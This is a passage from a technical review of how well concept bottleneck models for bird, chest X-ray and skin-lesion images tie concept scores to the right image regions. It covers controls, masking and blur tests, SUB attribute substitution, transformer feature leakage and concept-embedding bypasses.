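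The same pattern appeared in chest X-rays from CheXpert. A model trained on the ordinary labels produced maps that highlighted different areas for different findings. Models trained on class-level versions of the data, which kept only X-rays with one fixed set of findings, produced similar maps for all the findings in an X-ray. For "lung opacity", these maps overlapped the radiologists' outlines better than the ordinary model's did, probably because the shared area happened to be correct for that finding. The comparison is less clean than the one with cards because the class-level models had far fewer X-rays to train on and predicted the findings less accurately (58–64% against 75%).

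### Controls for a consistent result

Before crediting a model with consistent localisation, researchers should check how well a fixed guess does, using the part's average position in the training photographs as the peak for every test photograph. If this guess does as well as the concept map, the map gives no evidence that the model finds the part in each photograph.

This matters most when the photographs are cropped to the bird, as Saralajew and colleagues' were, because cropping makes the positions of body parts more predictable. Suppose half the birds face left, with the eye 50 pixels from the left edge of a 224-pixel image, and the rest face right, with the eye 50 pixels from the right edge. The average eye position is in the middle of the image, 62 pixels from the eye in every photograph, so guessing that position always misses if the tolerance is 34 pixels. The belly is near the middle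 whichever way the bird faces, so the same kind of guess could hit it most of the time. The 0.46 for body concepts therefore needs this control more than the 0.59 for head concepts.

Results measured with a loose tolerance should also be compared with a fixed guess, such as the centre of the image. Saralajew and colleagues report that about 95% of peaks are within half the image width of the right keypoint, with either kind of label, and take this as a sign that the peaks fall on the bird. But a circle of that radius around the centre covers 79% of the image, so always guessing the centre would score about 79% if the keypoints were spread evenly, and more if they cluster towards the middle. Their tables compare the two kinds of label with each other, but not with a fixed guess.

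A related control is to score each map against the part's position in a different photograph. The map contains no information about that photograph, so any remaining score comes from where the part usually is.

A different problem arises when researchers choose a unit because its map fits the part. They may be tempted to do this with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal features as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. These networks are trained without human labels, so their units have no names at first. Three of the models that Alshami and colleagues evaluated use them, with 6,144 or 8,192 units each. A researcher who wants a unit for yellow wings has to search thousands of candidates, and some will have maps that match the wing by luck.

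Picking the best-scoring unit from many can greatly overstate localisation. In CFM, one of these models, 6,545 units were active somewhere in the CUB photographs, but only about 95 in the average photograph, so a researcher may have few photographs for judging each unit. Suppose every unit's peak has a 16% chance of hitting the wing, independently of the others, and the researcher has 20 photographs for each unit. The average unit will hit the wing about three times, but the best of the 6,545 will probably hit it 10 or 11 times, an apparent localisation rate of 50–55%. With 200 photographs for each unit, the best would still reach about 26%.

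The remedy is to choose the unit on one set of photographs and report its score on another. In the example, the chosen unit's score would fall back to about 16%. Real units aren't independent, so the size of the effect will differ, but the same remedy applies.

Testing a unit on held-out photographs of the same species only guards against choosing one that scored well by chance. A unit that responds to something else on yellow-winged birds, or that always peaks where wings usually are, will do just as well on the new photographs. Holding out whole species is a harder test because some of the new species may combine the attributes differently. If the unit was chosen on species with yellow wings and black caps, testing it on a yellow-winged species with a brown cap would help to show whether it responds to the wings or the cap.

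## Removing or changing the evidence

A standard CBM gave the concept "forehead colour: grey" a probability of 86.4% on one photograph of a bird. When Huang and colleagues removed the bird's head from the picture and ran the model again, the probability fell only to 82.7%.

The researchers also made a Grad-CAM map for the concept, and it was strongest on the underside of the bird. The map agrees with the result of the removal, but it is a different kind of evidence. It comes from a single run on an unaltered photograph, and the features it marks can carry information from elsewhere on the bird. The score might therefore have changed just as little after the removal even if the map had peaked on the forehead. To find out whether a score depends on a part, researchers have to change the part and see whether the score changes.

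A drop of 3.7 points on one bird is hard to interpret, though, because removing the feet might have lowered the score just as much.

### From a drop to a contrast

Let $s_c(x)$ be the score for concept $c$ on photograph $x$, and let $x_{\setminus R}$ be the same photograph with region $R$ hidden. The drop is

$$\Delta_c(R)=s_c(x)-s_c(x_{\setminus R})$$

Hiding anything damages a picture, and a score may fall for that reason alone. The test therefore repeats the measurement with other regions and subtracts:

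$$\Delta_c(\text{named part})-\Delta_c(\text{random region}),\qquad \Delta_c(\text{named part})-\Delta_c(\text{unrelated part})$$

Suppose the yellow-winged bird's score of 0.93 falls to 0.50 when a researcher hides the wing, to 0.87 when they hide a random region, and to 0.53 when they hide the head. The drops are 0.43, 0.06 and 0.40. Hiding the wing lowers the score by 0.37 more than hiding the random region, which looks like clear dependence on the wing. But it lowers the score by only 0.03 more than hiding the head, so the score depends on the head almost as much. An unrelated part such as the head is a stricter control than a random region, which often lands on leaves or sky.

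The result also depends on which unrelated parts the researcher chooses. If the researcher averages over the head and five other parts that each cause a drop of 0.05, the average drop is 0.11 and the contrast rises to 0.32, which nearly hides the head's influence. Reporting the drop for each part separately, or at least the largest drop, is safer.

A small drop doesn't prove that the score doesn't depend on the part. A model might give a high score when it detects either a yellow wing or a black cap. Hiding only one of them then changes nothing, because the other is still visible. The researcher would have to hide both to discover that the score depends on either. The same problem occurs when two wings are visible and the mask covers only one.

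### Three measures of locality

Raman and colleagues turned the idea into three measures, which differ in how they change the photograph. In the formulas below, $g_j(x)$ is the score of concept $j$, $k$ is the number of concepts, and $L_j(x)$ is the region that belongs to concept $j$. Each formula gives the value for one photograph.

Locality leakage asks how far the score can move if the concept's own region stays the same and everything else may change:

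$$\text{leakage}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'\,=\,x\text{ on }L_j(x)}\big|g_j(x')-g_j(x)\big|$$

They find the worst picture $x'$ with projected gradient descent, which adjusts the outside pixels step by step in whatever direction moves the score most. Despite the similar name, this is different from concept leakage, in which information about the class gets into the concept scores.

Locality masking covers one region at a time. Let $M_i(x)$ be the photograph with the region of concept $i$ covered, and $S_j$ the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap with that of concept $j$. Then

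$$\text{relevant}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|g_j(M_j(x))-g_j(x)\big|$$

$$\text{irrelevant}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i\in S_j}\big|g_j(M_i(x))-g_j(x)\big|$$

A model that respects locality should have a high relevant value and a low irrelevant one.

Locality intervention uses only real pictures. It looks through the dataset $X$ for another picture with the same true value $c_j$ of the concept and the most different score:

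$$\text{intervention}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'\in X,\ c_j(x')=c_j(x)}\big|g_j(x')-g_j(x)\big|$$

This measure fell when the researchers trained on more combinations of concepts. It avoids unnatural pictures, but it is an imprecise test of where the evidence comes from, because the named part changes along with everything else. If one yellow wing is in full sun and another is in shade, even a model that uses only the wing could score them differently. Because the formula takes the maximum, a single mislabelled photograph can determine the result.

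Locality leakage has the opposite weakness. It is calculated from pixel patterns found by searching for the worst case, so it is weak evidence of what moves the score on an ordinary photograph. Raman and colleagues calculated it for simple pictures with one to eight positions, each containing a triangle or a square. They chose the shapes independently, so no shape gives any clue about another. Their concept predictors had three to seven layers and reached perfect accuracy, yet leakage was at least 0.4 for all of them and above 0.9 for those with seven layers. Deeper predictors leaked more even with the same number of parameters. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading pictures to the training data, didn't bring leakage below 0.6. Pixels outside a shape can therefore change its score even when the training data contain no shortcut.

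### Masking on birds and everyday scenes

For CUB, Raman and colleagues masked a circle around the centre of each part, with a radius of 0.3 times the image width. They left out any pixel that was closer to the centre of another part, and filled the rest with black. For the everyday scenes of COCO, they covered the bounding box of each object. These are the figures from the version they published in 2025:

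| Dataset | Model | Own region masked | Other region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| | ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

(ProbCBM represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors. Label-free CBMs get their concepts from language models instead of human labels.)

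For every model, masking the right part on CUB had almost the same effect as masking a wrong one. Raman and colleagues describe the standard CBM's gap as 4.7%, which must be a relative difference, since the values are only 0.006 apart. In one of their examples, the prediction for tail colour stays the same after they mask the tail, which they attribute to the model inferring the colour from the body or head.

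They also note that no masking value on CUB or COCO exceeds 15%, and conclude that the models can predict concepts even when the evidence is fully covered. That argument is weaker than the comparison between the columns, because the average includes concepts that are absent from the photograph, which make up about four in five of the 112. If a perfectly local model's score fell from 1 to 0 whenever the mask covered a part with the attribute, and stayed at 0 for absent attributes, the average change would be only about 0.2. The standard CBM's 0.113 is a little over half of that, so covering the right part has a sizeable effect. The problem is its 0.107 for the wrong parts, where a local model would be close to zero.

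The shape of the masks probably makes the gap on CUB look somewhat smaller than it should. Some feathers of a large wing lie closer to the back or tail than to the wing's centre, so they stay visible when the mask covers the "wing" and disappear when it covers the "back". Raman and colleagues got similar results with other radii, but this doesn't remove the problem. The standard CBM's gap is wider on COCO, where the boxes cover whole objects, though objects in a scene may also be less closely tied to each other than the parts of a bird.

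The choice of measure matters a lot for simple shapes. The standard CBM has the worst possible locality leakage, 1.000, against 0.724 for CEM and 0.635 for ProbCBM, but under masking it is by far the most local of the three. Its masking score of 0.500 is exactly what a perfectly local model should get if triangles and squares are equally common. Once the mask covers the shape, such a model has to output the same score $d$ whichever shape was there, so the average change is $d/2+(1-d)/2=1/2$. These rows are less certain than the others because the table lists masking values for the shapes, but Raman and colleagues write in its caption that they skipped masking on them.

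The CUB figures give little support to Raman and colleagues' suggestion that CEM and ProbCBM may help with locality partly because their leakage is lower. ProbCBM's scores barely change under any mask, whether it covers the right part or a wrong one.

### The blur test on two models

Saralajew and colleagues ran the full test, with both kinds of control, on two models trained with class-level labels: their patch-based BagNet and a CEM. For each concept that was present, they blurred the named part and measured how much the concept's score dropped. They averaged the results over groups of body parts so that parts with many concepts wouldn't dominate.

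| | Patch-based model | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Drop with the named part blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Contrast with random masks | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Contrast with unrelated parts | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Species predictions that changed | 29.1% | 19.4% |
| Image-concept pairs | 69,228 | 25,994 |

Saralajew and colleagues warn against comparing the drops across models, because the backbones, photograph preparation, score scales and tested pairs all differ. The patch-based model's drop is thirteen times the CEM's, but this doesn't show that it depends thirteen times as much on the named part. The patch-based model's scores are similarities from −1 to 1, while the CEM's are probabilities from 0 to 1. During training, the patch-based model converts its similarities to probabilities with an S-shaped function whose slope never exceeds a quarter, so its drop of 0.437 would be only about 0.1 on the probability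 scale.

Probabilities near 0 and 1 also barely change when the raw score does. If a raw score falls from 8 to 5, the probability falls from 0.9997 to 0.993, whereas an equal fall from 1 to −2 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.12. A very confident model can therefore lose a lot of evidence with little change in its output, which may partly explain the CEM's small drop.

Comparing the rows within each column avoids the difference in scale. Subtracting the contrasts from the drops shows that random masks lowered the CEM's scores by 0.017, half as much as masks on the named part. Masks on unrelated parts lowered them by 0.031, about nine-tenths as much as masks on the named part. The CEM's scores thus responded to damage anywhere on the bird, and hardly more to damage at the named part. For the patch-based model, random masks had about a fifth of the effect of masks on the named part, and masks on unrelated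 parts had about two-thirds.

Two-thirds is a lot for a model that computes each score from one small patch, and the head accounts for much of it. Blurring the head lowered the patch-based model's scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other named parts lowered the scores for their concepts by 0.135. The average drop of 0.437 therefore comes mostly from head concepts. For wings, bellies and tails, the drop isn't far above the average of 0.082 from random masks. This agrees with the model's concept maps, which often peaked on the head regardless of the concept.

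The CEM changed its predicted species in 19.4% of the pairs even though its concept scores hardly moved, so a user inspecting those scores couldn't tell why the prediction had changed. This can happen because the CEM passes a vector for each concept to the class predictor. The 19.4% doesn't show that the species prediction depended on the blurred part in particular, because the comparison has no matching rate for random masks. Blurring another part of the bird might have changed the prediction just as often.

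### Deletion in label-free models

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, tested concepts that come from a language model. They drew boxes around the parts in a sample of photographs, set every pixel inside the named part's box to zero, and calculated what share of the concept score remained. They also checked whether the strongest area of each Grad-CAM map contained a point marked on the part, so readers can compare where the maps are strongest with how much the score depends on the part. Besides birds, they used photographs of skin diseases from Fitzpatrick17k, in which they marked the lesions.

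| Model | CUB: map contains part | CUB: score kept | Skin: map contains lesion | Skin: score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 65.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| VLG-CBM | 53.8% | 90.4% | 64.8% | 88.7% |
| LCBM | 72.4% | 79.3% | 84.6% | 65.8% |

On CUB, the earlier label-free models LF-CBM and VLG-CBM kept 87% and 90% of the score after the part was removed. LCBM, which Jeon and colleagues trained to localise, still kept 79%.

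The skin results show why maps need a second test. LF-CBM's maps contained the lesion slightly more often than LCBM's, so the two models look about equal when judged by their maps. But deleting the lesion lowered LCBM's score by a third and LF-CBM's by only a fifth.

The percentages understate how much the models depend on the part. Jeon and colleagues first converted the raw scores to probabilities, which turns a raw score of zero, the boundary between present and absent, into 0.5. On CUB, LF-CBM lost 0.110 on average, so its scores must have started at about 0.86. If deletion had left the model undecided, its score would have fallen to 0.5, which is still 58% of the starting score. A fall from 100% to 87% is therefore almost a third of the way to being undecided. Jeon and colleagues also didn't delete control boxes, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with the named part.

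### Replacing one attribute

Hiding a wing removes all evidence about it, including its colour, its pattern and its presence. Suppose a model detects that a wing is visible and then infers the colour from the species. Its score for yellow wings would fall sharply when a researcher hides the wing, so it would pass the occlusion test with good contrasts. Painting the wing brown would show that the model doesn't use the wing's colour, because the score would stay high.

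Bader and colleagues built SUB for this kind of test. It contains 38,400 generated pictures of birds from 33 CUB species, with one attribute changed in each picture. It covers 768 combinations of a species and a new attribute, with 50 pictures of each.

Ordinary text-to-image models don't handle such requests well. When the researchers prompted FLUX.1-dev for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it produced an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures in parallel, starting from the same random noise. One prompt described a blue jay with a yellow crown. The other, for a guide picture, described only a bird with a yellow crown, which the model draws easily. The model makes a picture by removing noise step by step, estimating at each step what to remove. The researchers replaced the two pictures' estimates with their average, everywhere at first, then only where the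 estimates were similar, and eventually nowhere. The pictures therefore began alike and finished independently. The blue jay took on the guide's yellow crown, and the researchers discarded the guide. For patterns and beak shapes, the guide was a particular species, such as a song sparrow for a cone-shaped beak.

The researchers generated 500 pictures for each combination and used a separate vision-language model to detect the attribute in each picture. They kept the 50 pictures for which the model was correct and most confident, and dropped the combination if there weren't enough. People then checked 40 pictures per attribute, and the researchers removed attributes and combinations that had come out badly.

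The test has two scores. $S^+$ is the share of pictures in which the classifier detects the new attribute, and $S^-$ is the share in which it no longer predicts the old one. With $N$ pictures, and $\hat c_{\text{new}}$ and $\hat c_{\text{old}}$ as the classifier's yes-or-no predictions,

$$S^+=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbf{1}[\hat c_{\text{new}}(x)=1],\qquad S^-=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbf{1}[\hat c_{\text{old}}(x)=0]$$

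The scores on $S^+$ and $S^-$ need to be read together, because a model that always predicts "absent" scores 0% on $S^+$ and 100% on $S^-$. More generally, if a model ignores the picture and predicts both attributes equally often, its two scores sum to 100%. A higher sum means the model predicts the new attribute more often than the old one. The last column below gives this sum, which is not in the paper.

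| Model | $S^+$ | $S^-$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, class-level labels, independent | 40.8% | 51.6% | 92% |
| CBM, class-level labels, joint | 34.3% | 54.0% | 88% |
| CBM, instance-level labels, independent | 32.8% | 73.6% | 106% |
| CBM, instance-level labels, joint | 27.1% | 67.1% | 94% |
| CBM, trained separately for each concept | 0.4% | 100.0% | 100% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% | 133% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 191% |

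The CBMs with class-level labels had a concept accuracy of about 97% on ordinary CUB photographs, but on SUB they predicted the removed attribute more often than its replacement. Instance-level labels raised the sum only slightly.

Bader and colleagues stress that every model's $S^+$ is below 50%, which they treat as chance. But 50% is an odd baseline for concepts that are usually absent, and the sum is more informative. Judged by the sum, the CEM did respond to the changes, though far less than people did.

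This advantage didn't reappear in CBM-Bench. Alshami and colleagues tested six CBM variants on SUB and found $S^+$ between 28% and 34% and $S^-$ between 50% and 61%. Their CEM scored 32.6% and 52.3%. The two scores sum to less than 100% for every model (82% to 92%), so each model predicted the old attribute more often than the new one. The CEM's concept accuracy on CUB was 81% in Bader and colleagues' experiment and 96% in CBM-Bench, so its better result on SUB in the first experiment may be due more to how Bader and colleagues trained it than to its design.

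Both groups suggest that the models have memorised a list of attributes for each species. In one example from Bader and colleagues, a CBM given a blue jay with a yellow crown output exactly the blue jay's list. A model that always output the original species' list would miss every new attribute and keep every old one, so both scores would be close to zero. However, the tested models dropped the old attribute at least half the time. They may have detected part of the change, or mistaken the altered bird for another species and used that species' list.

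Large vision-language models followed the changes better. Bader and colleagues had them choose either one attribute from a group, such as the crown colours, or "none". The best model, EVA-CLIP, chose the new attribute in 46.8% of the pictures, compared with 9.3% for chance and 92.4% for people. It still chose the old attribute in 22.4%.

However, SUB doesn't test location. A score for "yellow crown" would pass even if it responded to yellow anywhere on the bird, so a good result on SUB still needs an occlusion test or a map alongside it.

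### Whether altered pictures are a fair test

When a test blacks out a bird's wing, the model's score may fall because the picture is unlike any it was trained on, and not because the wing is gone. Alshami and colleagues left masking tests out of CBM-Bench for this reason, writing that such tests "can introduce artifacts". Raman and colleagues say their own measures differ in this respect. Locality leakage can produce pictures very unlike the training data, masking produces pictures closer to it, and locality intervention uses only real pictures.

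A mask can also resemble the attribute it is meant to hide. If a researcher blacks out the wing to test "wing colour: black", the mask puts roughly the right colour in the right place, and the score may even rise. Raman and colleagues repeated their test with the average colour instead of black and reached the same conclusion.

Saralajew and colleagues used blurring, which looks more natural because photographs are often partly out of focus. But a blurred yellow wing is still yellow, so for colour concepts, a small drop after blurring could mean either that the model ignores the wing or that it can still detect the colour. Blur may also have a larger effect on a model that relies on fine texture in small patches than on one that uses the whole bird, which is another reason not to compare the two models' drops directly.

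Control masks are a more general solution, because a random or unrelated mask also makes the picture look strange. Subtracting its effect from the effect of masking the named part leaves what is specific to that part, provided the masks are similar in size and do similar damage. This doesn't work if the damage is so great that it hides the part's own effect. Two large and nearly equal drops could mean either that the model doesn't distinguish the parts or that any hole in the bird confuses it.

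The objection is weaker when masking barely changes the scores. In Raman and colleagues' test on CUB, the CEM's scores changed by about 0.035 whichever part the mask covered. If the oddness of the masked pictures had disrupted the model, its scores should have changed more. Saturated probabilities or a second source of evidence could instead explain such a small change. Researchers could also make masked pictures familiar to the model by adding them to the training data, although they would then be testing a different model.

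SUB avoids holes, but generated birds may differ from photographs in ways that people don't notice. Bader and colleagues partly addressed this when choosing the species. They generated 20 unaltered pictures of each candidate, gave them to a classifier trained on CUB, and kept only the 33 species for which it classified every picture correctly. The generator's style therefore didn't prevent that network from recognising these birds, although the CBMs under test are different networks. Keeping the pictures in which the new attribute was most obvious probably made the test easier than it would be with real photographs.

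A better control would also run each CBM on the unaltered generated birds. If a CBM gives an ordinary generated blue jay the same concept scores as a photographed one, the style of the pictures doesn't explain its failures on SUB. Testing the unaltered birds would also show how much the alteration changes each score. If a model's score for "yellow crown" rises from 0.02 on the ordinary blue jay to 0.40 on the altered one, the score clearly depends on the change, but SUB counts the result as a complete miss if the cut-off for "present" is 0.5.

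## How information from elsewhere reaches a concept score and the class decision

If blurring a bird's head lowers the score for its wing colour, information about the head has reached that score. The features at the wing's position may contain that information, or the network may compute the score from a large area of the photograph. Information can also reach the species prediction without passing through any concept score, in which case it does not appear in the scores or their maps.

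### Head features stored at the wing's position

Many methods that tie a concept to a part process the whole photograph first and then keep only the features at the part's position. Aniraj and colleagues call this late masking, because it discards the rest of the picture after the network has already mixed it in. In a vision transformer the mixing starts in the first layer, where attention updates each patch of the picture with a weighted average of all the patches. Under early masking, the researchers set the attention between different parts to zero in every layer, so the features for the wing depend only on wing patches. If $R_k$ is the region of part $k$, $F_p(x)$ the features at position $p$ and $h$ the network, the two versions are

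$$v^k_{\text{late}}=\frac{1}{|R_k|}\sum_{p\in R_k}F_p(x),\qquad v^k_{\text{early}}=h(x_{R_k})$$

The timing of masking matters even when the mask is perfect. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) tested early and late masking on Waterbirds, a dataset of CUB birds placed on land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds have the matching background. With correct outlines of the birds, accuracy on the hardest group of test pictures was 84.0% with late masking and 97.2% with early masking. The late-masked features had kept background information that the mask was supposed to remove.

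To measure the same problem between the parts of one object, the 2026 study uses part specificity. For each of the regions into which their part-discovery model divides the birds, the researchers train a simple linear classifier on the region's features to predict the attributes of every part. For a named part $g$, such as the wing, let $\mathcal{K}_g^+$ be the regions that match it and $\mathcal{K}_g^-$ the others. If $\text{mAP}_g^k$ is the mean average precision for the attributes of $g$ using region $k$, then

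$$\text{PS}_g=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}_g^+|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{K}_g^+}\text{mAP}_g^k-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}_g^-|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{K}_g^-}\text{mAP}_g^k$$

The final score averages this over all parts. A score of zero means wing attributes are as easy to predict from the rest of the bird as from the wing. The table gives the results for five widely used pretrained transformers.

| Network | CUB, late | CUB, early | CelebA, late | CelebA, early |
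|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv1 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With late masking, the right part has almost no advantage on either dataset. Aniraj and colleagues say early masking raises the score about threefold on CUB, but only DINOv3 improves that much, and the average over the seven networks they tested with both early and late masking is closer to twofold. On the faces of CelebA, early masking raises the score roughly four- to fifteenfold.

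### Telling leakage from real correlation

A low part specificity doesn't prove that features have leaked from one part to another. If yellow heads usually go with yellow wings, a network that processes only the head can still predict wing colour well. Early masking shows how strong this correlation is, because the head's features then contain no information from the wing.

Suppose that average precision for wing attributes is 0.36 from the wing's features and 0.34 from the head's with late masking, and 0.34 and 0.27 with early masking. Part specificity, the difference between the wing and head scores, is then 0.02 with late masking and 0.07 with early masking. The isolated head's score of 0.27 must come from attributes that occur together in the data. The increase in the head's score from 0.27 to 0.34 under late masking indicates leakage.

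The comparison between birds (CUB) and faces (CelebA) fits this account. Attributes are less correlated across the parts of a face than across those of a bird, so isolating the parts raises part specificity much more on CelebA. On CUB, part specificity stays low even when no features can leak. The two datasets' scores aren't fully comparable, though, because average precision is about half as high on CUB as on CelebA, which leaves less room for a difference between parts.

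Early masking may also disturb the network. These networks learned from large, mostly intact areas of pictures, and an isolated leg may cover only a few patches. If this makes the features worse, predictions from the wrong parts could fall, and the test would count the fall as leakage. The classifier also seems to receive different inputs in the two versions. Late masking averages the patch features, while early masking uses a summary token, an extra position in a transformer that gathers information from the patches it can attend to.

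Aniraj and colleagues also trained a network to work on isolated parts, which gives some idea of how much information the isolation removes. Average precision fell only from 34.7% to 34.2% on CUB, but from 72.0% to 63.5% on CelebA. They attribute the losses to the removal of shortcuts, which is plausible for CelebA. But the figures would be the same if some attributes legitimately needed context, for example if a "big nose" can only be judged against the rest of the face.

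The isolation isn't quite complete either, because the part-discovery model processes the whole photograph before it draws the regions. The outline and position of the head region can therefore carry information about the bird's posture or proportions. The 2025 paper on two-stage transformers notes a more serious version of this problem in earlier work, where a network trained to choose a mask for a classifier could encode the class in the mask's pattern. In the part specificity test, both versions use the same regions, so this should affect the difference between their scores less than the scores themselves.

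Findings on chest X-rays aren't tied to a fixed part, so they need a different measure. For each finding, Aniraj and colleagues took the region whose features gave it the highest score and checked whether that region overlapped the radiologists' outline at all. With RAD DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, the overlap rate averaged 0.53 with late masking and 0.62 with early masking. More than half of this gain comes from one of the ten findings, pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can collapse it). Its rate rose from 0.40 to 0.90, but the pneumothorax rates for all the networks are multiples of a tenth, so they may be based on as few as ten X-rays. Without pneumothorax, the averages are 0.54 and 0.59.

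### How a patch picks up information about the whole picture

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) points out that transformers mix information between patches so early that a patch's position may not match the location of the evidence behind its features. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) finds that in some vision transformers, background patches have higher scores for the object's class than the patches on the object.

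This can happen through the summary token, which collects information from the patches. Patches can also attend to the summary token and copy that information into their own features. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, traced this path in a large version of DINOv2 using 100 photographs. They followed the background patches that later attracted unusually strong attention from the summary token. At layer 15, an average of 40% of these patches' attention went to the summary token. This was some layers before their features grew abnormally large and the summary token began to concentrate on them.

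The order of events doesn't prove cause, but capping the attention that patches could give to the summary reduced the abnormality, and tighter caps reduced it more. When patches could give the summary no attention, the size of the abnormal patches' features fell by 76%, and the attention those patches received from the summary fell by about 60%.

They also prove a result for a simplified transformer in which the summary keeps pointing in the same direction. Let $\rho_\ell$ be the largest difference between any patch and the summary at layer $\ell$, relative to the size of the summary. If every patch gives the summary at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its attention, then

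$$\rho_{\ell+1}\le\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho_\ell$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at most 29% of the original difference remains after 24 layers. Real transformers have learned projections and other steps that the proof leaves out, so the 29% bound is only an illustration.

A wing patch could pick up species information in the same way. Early masking prevents this and also stops wing patches from attending directly to patches on the head, which blocking the summary alone would not do.

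### Scores computed from a wide view

Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each feature could depend on. They trained models on class-level concept labels alone, with no species labels, and then froze the concept scores. Afterwards, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the species from those scores. The probe's accuracy measures how much species information a linear classifier can recover from them.

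| Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33-pixel patch | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17-pixel patch | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9-pixel patch | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Chance accuracy is 0.5%. The drop of 29 points from the first row to the second suggests that much of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from beyond a local patch. But concept accuracy falls as well, so some of the lost information may be legitimate evidence about the attributes. This is clearest in the last row, where concept accuracy is 76.2%. A model that always predicted "absent" would do better, because about four in five concept labels are "absent". The 15.9% is therefore better evidence of poor concept detection than of how much information leaks. Saralajew and colleagues also caution that changing the network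 may alter more than its field of view.

To estimate how much species information concept scores should contain, they gave classifiers only the annotators' instance-level labels for the 112 concepts, without the image. The best of the three kinds of classifier they tried, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the birds. The 33-pixel model's 42.8% is close to this, while ResNet50's 72.1% is almost twice as high.

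The 37.5% is a reference point, not a ceiling, partly because yes-or-no labels leave out visible detail. For example, two species may both have yellow wings, but one's are lemon and the other's are mustard. A score that reflects the shade could separate them using only the wing.

Because annotators make errors, a model's concept scores can also identify the class better than the labels it was trained on, even if the model uses only the named part. Suppose all birds of one species have yellow wings and no birds of another do, but annotators get the colour wrong in 20% of photographs. Their labels then identify the species 80% of the time. A model trained on many such labels, using only the wings, would learn to output about 0.8 for yellow wings and 0.2 for the others, and a classifier could separate the species perfectly from those scores.

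The 37.5% reference is also a poor match for the models in the table, which learned class-level labels. Those labels identify every species uniquely, so the matching reference would be 100%, and a score above 37.5% is hardly surprising. Models trained on instance-level labels give a fairer test. The scores of a standard CBM trained that way gave 57.2% species accuracy, almost 20 points more than the labels themselves, while those of the 33-pixel model gave only 25.2%.

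The standard CBM was trained on concepts and species together, which gave it another source of species information. When Saralajew and colleagues added species training to the 33-pixel model with class-level labels, the accuracy of predicting species from its scores rose from 43% to 55%, but its concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. The species loss had pushed the scores towards whatever distinguished the species and away from the named attributes. A small field of view doesn't prevent this, nor does it prevent the model from using a patch on the head to score a wing attribute.

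Species information could also enter through the overall strength of the features. An ordinary concept score before conversion to a probability is, apart from any constant,

$$w_c\cdot F=\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert F\rVert\cos\theta_c$$

where $F$ is the feature vector that all concepts share and $\theta_c$ is its angle to the concept's weights $w_c$. A longer $F$ makes many scores more extreme at once. When the researchers fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy barely changed (82.8% to 81.6%), but species accuracy collapsed from 39.8% to 3.4%. They conclude that the length carries class information. The collapse may have a duller explanation, however. Fixing the lengths confines the raw scores to between −1 and 1, and an ordinary conversion then gives probabilities between 27% and 73%, which leaves the class predictor much less variation to learn from.

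### Class information that bypasses the scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, relaxed the strict bottleneck to get better accuracy when the concept list is short. For each concept, their model computes two vectors from the photograph: $c^+$ for the case that the concept is present and $c^-$ for the case that it is absent. The concept score $p$ comes from both vectors, and the model then uses it to mix them:

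$$p=\sigma(w^+\cdot c^++w^-\cdot c^-+b),\qquad \hat c=p\,c^++(1-p)\,c^-$$

Here $\sigma$ converts a raw score to a probability, and $w^+$, $w^-$ and $b$ are learned. The class predictor receives the mixed vectors $\hat c$ for all concepts. With 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, it receives 1,792 numbers, but a user normally sees only the 112 scores.

Two birds can both score 0.93 for "wing colour: yellow" and still have different vectors, because the model computes $c^+$ separately for each photograph. The vectors seem to contain more information than their names suggest. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for white wings, birds with and without white wings formed two clusters, and within each cluster birds of the same species lay close together. They also trained a CEM on only 28 of the 112 concepts, and a linear classifier could predict the other 84 from its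 vectors with 94.3% accuracy. They present both results as signs of a rich, interpretable representation. The results also show that a vector named after one attribute can carry information about the species, and that the vectors together carry information about unlisted attributes.

Corrections leave this extra information in place. If a birder sets the score to 1, the class predictor receives all of $c^+$, including its details about the photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that such information also explains why CEMs can withstand a few wrong corrections.

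Saralajew and colleagues measured the bypass by training a linear probe to predict the species from the exposed scores, then subtracting the probe's accuracy from the model's. For CEMs, they trained another probe on the vectors.

| | CEM, class-level | CEM, instance-level | CBM, class-level | CBM, instance-level |
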